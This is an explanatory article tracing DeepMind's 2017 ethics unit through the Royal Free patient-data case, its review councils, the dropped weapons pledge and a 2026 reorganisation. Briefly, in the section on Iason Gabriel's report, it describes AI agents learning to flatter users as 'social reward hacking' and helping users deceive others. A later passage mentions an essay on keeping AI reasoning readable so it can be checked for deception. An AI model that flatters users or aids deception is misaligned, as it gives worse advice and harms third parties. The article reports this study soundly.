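DeepMind's main safeguard was openness, including a promise to publish all the unit's research online in full. Readers could then check the findings but would not learn which studies the company had decided against.

Lomas also wanted DeepMind to name the members of its ethics and safety board, or at least explain why it would not. Alex Hern of the Guardian noted that the board's membership was still secret. Mustafa Suleyman told Temperton that the board included some outside members and had been "reasonably successful", but the public could not check this.

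In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's 1843 magazine, Hodson cited a source close to both companies who said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the arrangement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". It made sense for the founders to sit on a board meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, but that board would be a weak check on the founders themselves.

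### The Royal Free case

Several outlets covering the launch of DeepMind's ethics unit also mentioned a dispute over hospital records. The Register joked in its headline that such a unit might have been useful earlier, when DeepMind "ate 1.6m NHS patient details".

The Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which runs the London hospital, had signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind, on 30 September 2015. According to Inside Privacy, the agreement let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, which identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, its kidney injury app.

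The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately told patients it would use their data in the test, and they "would not have reasonably expected" it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) counted breaches of at least four of the Act's eight principles. The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, show how it would respect patients' confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on their privacy and commission an audit.

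The trust paid no fine, although the maximum was £500,000. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) gives a likely reason: the law allowed a fine only for a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and this breach was hard to describe in those terms.

The ruling was against the trust, not DeepMind. Data protection law distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an independent review had cleared DeepMind of breaking the law because it was only a processor. IAPP did not name the reviewers, so they may have been the panel DeepMind itself had appointed to examine its health work.

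Even if DeepMind broke no law, it had accepted the records of people who did not know about the test. A spokesperson admitted that the company had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". When Temperton raised the case, Suleyman replied that the rules were ambiguous and still developing, and that DeepMind had taken "serious measures" to be open, including creating the health panel. Temperton suggested in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that the unit might spot similar problems and deal with them in public. By Temperton's timetable, DeepMind started preparing the unit about half a year after signing the agreement and more than a year before the ruling. The ruling therefore cannot have prompted the unit, though the dispute may well have influenced its design.

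The health panel is the best available test of how much outside advisers could do at DeepMind. Mike Bracken, a member, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the event said he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. They also said he had asked Suleyman to give its members powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. Hodson reported that Suleyman scoffed at the idea, while DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of the exchange. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended the arrangement as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members owed no duty of confidentiality and could say publicly whatever they found.

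Huppert and Bracken were describing different kinds of influence. A reviewer who can speak freely can embarrass a company, which works if the company cares about its reputation and the reviewer finds out in time. A director can vote on a plan before anyone carries it out. The unit's Fellows had only the reviewer's kind of influence.

In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services, and to Hodson the takeover seemed to break that promise. DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with each hospital's consent, and that Google still could not use the data for its other products. DeepMind may have kept the promise in that narrower sense, but the promise's original appeal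 was that Google would not run the service at all.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also raised the Royal Free case when it responded to the launch in October 2017. It thought the case had shown that a project that ignores people's preferences can lose public confidence, however much good it might do. At a Conservative Party conference event that week, Antony Walker of techUK, a trade association, had called for an independent expert body on data and AI. The council thought DeepMind's unit would be an important source of knowledge but could not be that body, because it was part of DeepMind and so of Google. It looked instead to the Royal Society and the British Academy, and asked whether the government would add "more hard-edged" regulation.

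This criticism is narrower than Lomas's and harder to answer. Even if the unit's research was entirely honest, the public would still have had reason to want a second opinion from someone DeepMind did not employ.

### Drawing experts in-house

Temperton asked whether a company owned by Google was "stockpiling the best talent". Few people in 2017 understood both machine learning and its social effects, so each one DeepMind hired left fewer at universities and regulators who might examine the company from outside.

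Diane Coyle thought the worry was mostly unfounded, partly because of the obstacles to interdisciplinary work at universities. She also believed DeepMind was sincere and said "you can be too cynical about it". Nick Bostrom said it would be concerning if there were only one voice on these issues, whether from a company, a government or "some nutty academic", but that there were many. He added "the more the merrier", but said that over time the public should pay more attention to those who produced useful research.

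Coyle and Bostrom were both Fellows of the unit, and people rarely join a project they think is a mistake. Coyle's point about universities is a persuasive reason to do interdisciplinary work elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why a technology company should host it when an independent institute could also bring the disciplines together. Bostrom's answer depends on the other voices remaining strong, which is less certain if companies can pay more.

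Suleyman expected the question and said he shared some of the concern. He told Temperton that the field needed "ten times more academic resource" and that no organisation could do the work alone. The unit's grants to universities could help with that. But if experts were as scarce as Suleyman said, each one who moved to DeepMind was a greater loss to everyone else. The unit alone, though, was too small to have left many departments without experts.

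### What the unit published and when it ended

The unit planned to publish original interdisciplinary research online from 2018, according to BrainStation's *DeepMind’s New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics*. Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac of DeepMind published a paper on fairness in 2019, and their colleague Iason Gabriel published one on values in 2020. The unit had set out to study both areas. It is hard to say how much it contributed to these papers, since a research scientist at DeepMind could work on fairness without belonging to the unit.

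On 3 September 2019, DeepMind (2019) still listed the unit as a resource for its podcast listeners. Suleyman, the unit's best-known advocate, had gone on leave in August. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that his leave followed controversy over some of the projects he had led. He later left Google for a venture capital firm. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* described his years at Google as marked by struggles to make sure that the company used DeepMind's AI ethically.

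DeepMind does not appear to have announced the unit's closure or Legassick's departure, so neither has a firm date. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams to form Google DeepMind, which still employs ethicists. That alone would not show that the 2017 approach lasted. A company can fund a lot of ethics research without achieving what Legassick and Harding wanted, which was for ethical research to affect what engineers built and for society's priorities to affect what the company did.

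### Iason Gabriel's work

Gabriel's career is the best evidence that ethical research affected engineering. According to The Next Web's account of Baird's 2026 Guardian profile, Gabriel was for a time the only philosopher at any leading AI laboratory, and his job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what engineers were building. Suleyman had wanted a range of specialists in-house, so the presence of only one philosopher suggests that at least one part of the plan was slow to grow.

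Gabriel and his team later wrote a 267-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. They described alignment as a relationship between four parties: the agent, its user, its developer and society. An agent can please one party while failing another. For example, an agent trained to win its user's approval may learn to flatter, which Gabriel called "social reward hacking". The user then enjoys the conversation but gets worse advice. An agent might also serve its user at society's expense by helping them deceive somebody else.

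Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work. This specific product change is close to what Legassick and Harding had promised, but it costs Google fairly little. One question in the profile was whether ethicists could still hold their ground when much more money was at stake. Demis Hassabis had described the competition in AI as "wartime".

### Google DeepMind's review bodies

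Google DeepMind has since set up bodies with a more formal role than the unit had. According to its *Responsibility & Safety* page as of March 2026, a Responsibility and Safety Council evaluated research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chaired it. The council also reviewed ethics and safety assessments and monitored new risks, according to Google DeepMind's December 2025 statement about its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

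A separate AGI Safety Council, under Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from future systems. In an earlier statement on AGI, Google DeepMind (2025) said this council analysed risks, recommended safety measures and worked closely with the other council. In 2017, separate bodies had handled ethical research and AGI, with little visible connection between them.

These arrangements preserve part of the approach, since people inside the company review its projects on ethical grounds and the public knows who leads the reviews. But the three named leaders are all senior people at Google DeepMind, one of them a founder, so the impartiality problem that Lomas raised in 2017 remains. The company also describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as "advising and partnering with" its teams. The published descriptions give no example of a project that either council stopped, so their influence is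 hard to judge.

### The weapons pledge

In 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise from Google that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or weapons. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, reported that the pledge "is no more" (Perrigo, 2025). By then, Google was selling services that contained DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. That year, Google also removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its AI Principles, the standard that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies.

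When Perrigo asked whether this was a compromise, Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win, so AI companies needed to work with governments. Capable AI was also freely available by then, so a refusal by Google would do less to restrict access than it once would have. Hassabis thought Google DeepMind might even have a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where it had unusual skills.

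He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. That may be true of the test, but the pledge also let an engineer point to a ban on weapons work and refuse a project without having to prove that its harms outweighed its benefits. The result of a balancing test depends on who does the weighing, and at Google that is the company that would earn the money. Hassabis's case for helping democracies defend themselves is serious, but it could have supported narrow exceptions for defensive work without removing the ban.

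In the Guardian profile, King offered the comparison of a knife-maker, who cannot control how people use a knife but can cover the blade and warn them. Legassick and Harding had started from the opposite position, that technology is not neutral and its makers share responsibility for its effects. The comparison also fits military contracts poorly, because Google knows who these customers are, negotiates the terms and can refuse to sell.

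Some employees thought Google should have refused to sign its agreement with the Pentagon, and Alex Turner, a technical safety researcher, resigned over it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner describes drafting red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed. Turner says the company signed without evaluating the proposal. This is one side's account, from someone who lost the dispute, but it suggests that an employee with a detailed ethical objection to a major contract had no reliable way to get a decision on it and had to approach senior people one by one.

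### The 2026 reorganisation

Fortune (2026) listed the "very public fight" with staff over defence contracts among the laboratory's troubles in a difficult year, along with delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would move to a new role and Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind.

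Later that month, news broke that Google would move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported fears inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raised a concern about access.

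Google had argued for the reverse only two years before, when it moved responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024. *Building for our AI future* said the move would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Suleyman had given much the same reason in 2017 for hiring ethicists instead of reading their papers. A team in global affairs might be better placed to influence policy across Google, and it could still work with engineers if they let it see models early enough. But it would report to people whose job is to defend the company's interests to governments. The team was more than three times the size DeepMind had planned for its ethics unit, so headcount is a poor guide to whether the 2017 approach survived.

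Another part of the approach reappeared in September 2026, when researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about a world with AGI. In their introduction to it, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, one of the unit's Fellows in 2017, called for "interdisciplinary thinking". Its first essays included an evaluation of eleven economic policies for coping with disruption from AI, and an argument by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan for keeping AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception. Contributors write for themselves, under a disclaimer that their essays should not be taken as Google's official view, so they can recommend things Google might dislike, though Google can ignore their recommendations.
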